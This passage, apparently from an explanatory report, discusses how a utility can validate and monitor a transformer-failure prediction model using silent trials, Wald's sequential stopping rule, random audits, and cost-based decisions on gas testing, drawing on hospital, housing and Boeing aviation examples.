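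Utilities normally follow up when a gas test looks suspicious. Draper and Dukarm's *Advancements in Dissolved Gas Analysis* describes the test as a non-intrusive screen for a whole fleet, after which suspicious transformers can go on to more invasive and expensive tests. That makes sense when nobody has a reason to suspect a particular unit. Here the model has already flagged the unit, so a reassuring result needs more follow-up than a suspicious one.

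### Running the model alongside existing practice

Before acting on a new model, the utility can run it on live data while planners choose the work as before. The utility records the recommendations without showing them to the planners, and later compares them with what happened. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and software developers call it shadow mode.

Tests on past data can miss serious faults that a silent trial reveals. *The silent trial* describes a hospital model that had an AUROC of 0.90 on past data but only 0.50 on live data. After its developers dealt with changes in the data and possible biases, and added relevant inputs, it reached 0.85 in one silent trial and 0.91 in the next. The faulty version harmed no patients because nobody had acted on its output.

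A drop that large may be unusual. In *DEPLOYR*'s silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results, the live AUROC was generally several points lower than on past data. One likely cause is that some inputs in the historical database weren't available when the live model made its prediction. A transformer model could have this problem if crews enter their repair notes two weeks after a visit. *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final decision to launch on the silent trial's figures.

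A silent trial also shows how the model's list differs from what the organisation already does. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) describes one in Allegheny County. In September 2022, a model listed the 100 tenants facing eviction with the highest predicted risk of homelessness, while the county kept giving rental assistance through its existing process. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, compared with about 2% of all tenants facing eviction. Of those 22, 17 had neither asked for help nor received it.

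The trial couldn't show whether assistance would have kept those 17 people housed, so the researchers planned a randomised trial to find out. Twelve of the 100 did receive assistance under existing practice, which may have prevented some of them from becoming homeless, so the 22% hit rate is probably an underestimate. A silent trial should also include a simple rule for comparison. On past data, ranking tenants by how recently they had been homeless found 23% of the people the county's process missed, compared with 28% for the model.

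The length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts, as *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains. A model that predicts failures within 12 months needs a trial of at least a year. If 70 of the 100 recommended transformer replacements are needed and existing practice would catch only half of those 70, a year-long silent trial would allow 35 failures, at a net cost of $14 million.

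*AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. In the first month, the utility could run the gas test on oil from all 100 transformers the model picked, along with 100 others so that planners can't tell which are which, and replace any that look dangerous. Within weeks, the utility would learn how well the model agrees with the gas test, but not how many of those transformers would have failed.

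After the silent trial, the utility can start acting on the recommendations in one district. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for language-model features, with a limited rollout and stopping criteria chosen in advance. *From compute to care*, an account of introducing a hospital warning system, reports that silent testing and a phased launch revealed unexpected faults in the models and data. The hospital also needed a plan for periods when the system was down, and a utility needs one for periods when it halts its model.

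### A stopping rule

The 200 recommended inspections give the utility a steady supply of outcomes. Suppose an inspection costs $2,000 and finding a fault early saves $10,000. At a hit rate of 20%, five inspections cost $10,000 and find one fault on average, so the list only breaks even. During the silent trial the hit rate was 40%, and the utility wants to notice quickly if it falls to 20%.

Checking the hit rate every week with an ordinary statistical test would cause too many false alarms, because each check is another chance to be misled by bad luck. A sequential test allows for repeated checks. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines it as a test that keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit, no matter when monitoring stops. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed AI, traces the field back at least to Abraham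 Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945.

Wald's test keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are at a hit rate of 20% to how likely they are at 40%. The ratio starts at 1. A hit multiplies it by 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, and a miss multiplies it by 0.80/0.60 = 1.33. The utility accepts a 5% risk of halting a good model and a 10% risk of failing to halt a bad one, so the limits are

halt if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18

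conclude that the model is still good if it falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.105

The upper limit works because every sequence of results that reaches 18 is at least 18 times as likely at 20% as at 40%. At 20%, such sequences should occur about 90% of the time, so at 40% they can occur at most 5% of the time (90%/18). The same reasoning gives the lower limit.

Ten straight misses give a ratio of 1.33¹⁰ = 17.8, just short of the limit, and the eleventh raises it to 23.7. Eleven straight misses therefore trigger a halt. Each hit allows two or three more misses:

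| Hits so far | Misses that trigger a halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 23 |

Four straight hits are enough to conclude that the model is still good. By Wald's approximation, the test averages 26 inspections when the hit rate is 20% and 19 when it is 40%. A test with a fixed number of inspections would need about 44 for the same error risks. If the true rate is 30%, the test halts the model about 40% of the time, so a utility that considers 30% unacceptable has to choose a different pair of rates.

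A decline that follows a good run is harder to detect. If the utility never restarted the test, and the model's hit rate fell to 20% after about 100 inspections at 40%, the earlier good results would delay the alarm until roughly 140 inspections after the fall. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) solves this by starting a new test at every observation and raising the alarm when any test reaches its limit. This creates more chances of a false alarm. A healthy model will produce eleven straight misses, enough to trigger the alarm, about once every 690 inspections, and other patterns can trigger it too. The utility may therefore want a higher limit.

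If crews inspect the 200 transformers from highest score to lowest, the hit rate will probably fall along the way, even if the model hasn't gotten worse. Inspecting them in random order avoids this. The rule covers only flagged units, so the utility still needs the random audit.

*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) takes a related approach. It raises an alarm only when the decision in use has become inadequate by more than a set tolerance, so data changes that don't affect the decision shouldn't trigger one. It fixes the number of reviews in advance and divides the false-alarm risk among them. With 12 monthly reviews and a total risk of 5%, each review gets about 0.4%.

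After a halt, the utility returns to its old inspection schedule and looks for the cause, which could be a broken sensor feed rather than the model. It shouldn't restart the model just because the next few inspections go well. A repaired model should go through another silent trial.

### False alarms in aviation and power maintenance

Boeing manages thousands of maintenance alerts across its aircraft. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025), by Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice, describes a process that resembles parts of the transformer procedure. Engineers set a minimum performance for each alert based on costs, then test it on live data with early users. After release, airlines have a "burn-in" period to get used to the alert before formal performance reporting begins. A review board decides when to retire an alert. Sindewald,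 Latini and Rice warn that never retiring any can lead to fatigue and distrust among operators.

One example is a valve that controls cooling air on the 737 MAX. Boeing developed alerts for a tear in the valve's seal, and the supplier later modified the valve to prevent most such failures. The alerts are obsolete on modified valves, so Boeing is suppressing them for airlines that report having made the change. Otherwise, a model of the old valve could keep producing false alarms about the modified one.

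Sindewald and colleagues save effort by calculating precision and recall only for the alerts that airlines least often accept and complete. This should find alerts that mechanics consider useless, but it would miss an alert that mechanics accept out of habit, even if it often leads them to remove sound parts. Adding a few randomly chosen accepted alerts to the alerts they review would fix this.

Under voluntary FAA guidance, operators without a formal surveillance programme should have a way to report both kinds of error: faults that a certified system missed and maintenance later confirmed, and faults it detected that a shop test didn't confirm. An operator that reported both would have the numbers needed to estimate the system's hit rate and recall.

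Published figures for the cost of false alarms are hard to find. Sindewald and colleagues leave quantitative results to future work. T&D World's *Power Sector Performance Still Hampered by Transformer Monitoring Inefficiencies* claims that false alarms from on-site gas monitors disrupt maintenance schedules and create unforeseen costs, but the article promotes one company's new monitor. Gutschi, Furian and Voessner, in *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Imperfect Predictive Maintenance Models in Discrete Manufacturing*, warn that in the worst case, missed or false alarms can make a production system perform worse than it did without predictions. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* shows that the concern is still current.

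In the invented fleet, a 40% hit rate means that 120 of the 200 inspections are false alarms. These cost $240,000, or $3,000 for each fault found. At a 20% hit rate, there are 160 false alarms, which cost $8,000 per fault found. These figures exclude the cost of crews starting to ignore the list, which could be larger and is much harder to measure.

### When no test is possible in time

Sometimes a planner has to decide before a laboratory can analyse the oil. Suppose an alarm indicates that a transformer may fail tonight. Taking it out of service for two days costs $20,000, and letting it fail has a net cost of $400,000. Taking it out is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above

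$20,000 / $400,000 = 5%

The planner should estimate the chance that the alarm is real from the log, not from the model's stated confidence. If 6 of the last 40 such alarms were real, the rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 29%. The whole interval is above 5%, so the planner should switch the transformer off and then test it. Switching it off is also easier to undo than replacing it, so it is a good first response when there is little evidence.

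If the log has too few similar alarms to give a useful rate, it is safer to do what the organisation did before it had the model. Similarly, the FAA notes that when monitoring data are missing, a technician may have to go back to doing the maintenance task by hand.

### When failures are too rare to count

The utility's 50 largest transformers might have one failure every four years between them. At that rate, a stopping rule based on failures would take decades to reach a conclusion. The utility can instead count earlier signs, such as a confirmed rise in acetylene or damage found when it opens a replaced unit. It can also pool its records with those of other utilities.

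An early sign is only a proxy for failure, though. A model could become very good at predicting gas levels without getting better at predicting failures, much as the health score described earlier predicted costs well and illness badly. The utility should therefore keep its routine inspections of these units whatever the model recommends. Similarly, the FAA does not allow aircraft operators to use a monitoring system in place of a required inspection.

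### When checking costs more than it saves

For a small transformer that costs $1,500 to replace, the gas test saves at most 0.30 × 0.80 × $1,500 = $360 per recommendation, less than its $500 price. The utility should replace these units without testing each one. It should still open a random sample of the transformers it removes, because otherwise it won't notice if the share of unneeded replacements rises from 30% to 60%. The sample is meant to show whether the policy is still right for the other units, so it doesn't have to recover its cost on the units inspected.

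A test that saves money today can also stop doing so as the model improves. With 2% wrong clearances, the $500 gas test on the $60,000 transformers breaks even when about 15% of the recommended replacements are unneeded. Below that, the test saves less by preventing unneeded replacements than it loses through failures of bad units it wrongly cleared. The utility could then stop testing every recommendation, or require a second test before cancelling a replacement. Either way, it needs an up-to-date estimate of how many replacements are unneeded, which it can get only by continuing to open some of the transformers it removes.
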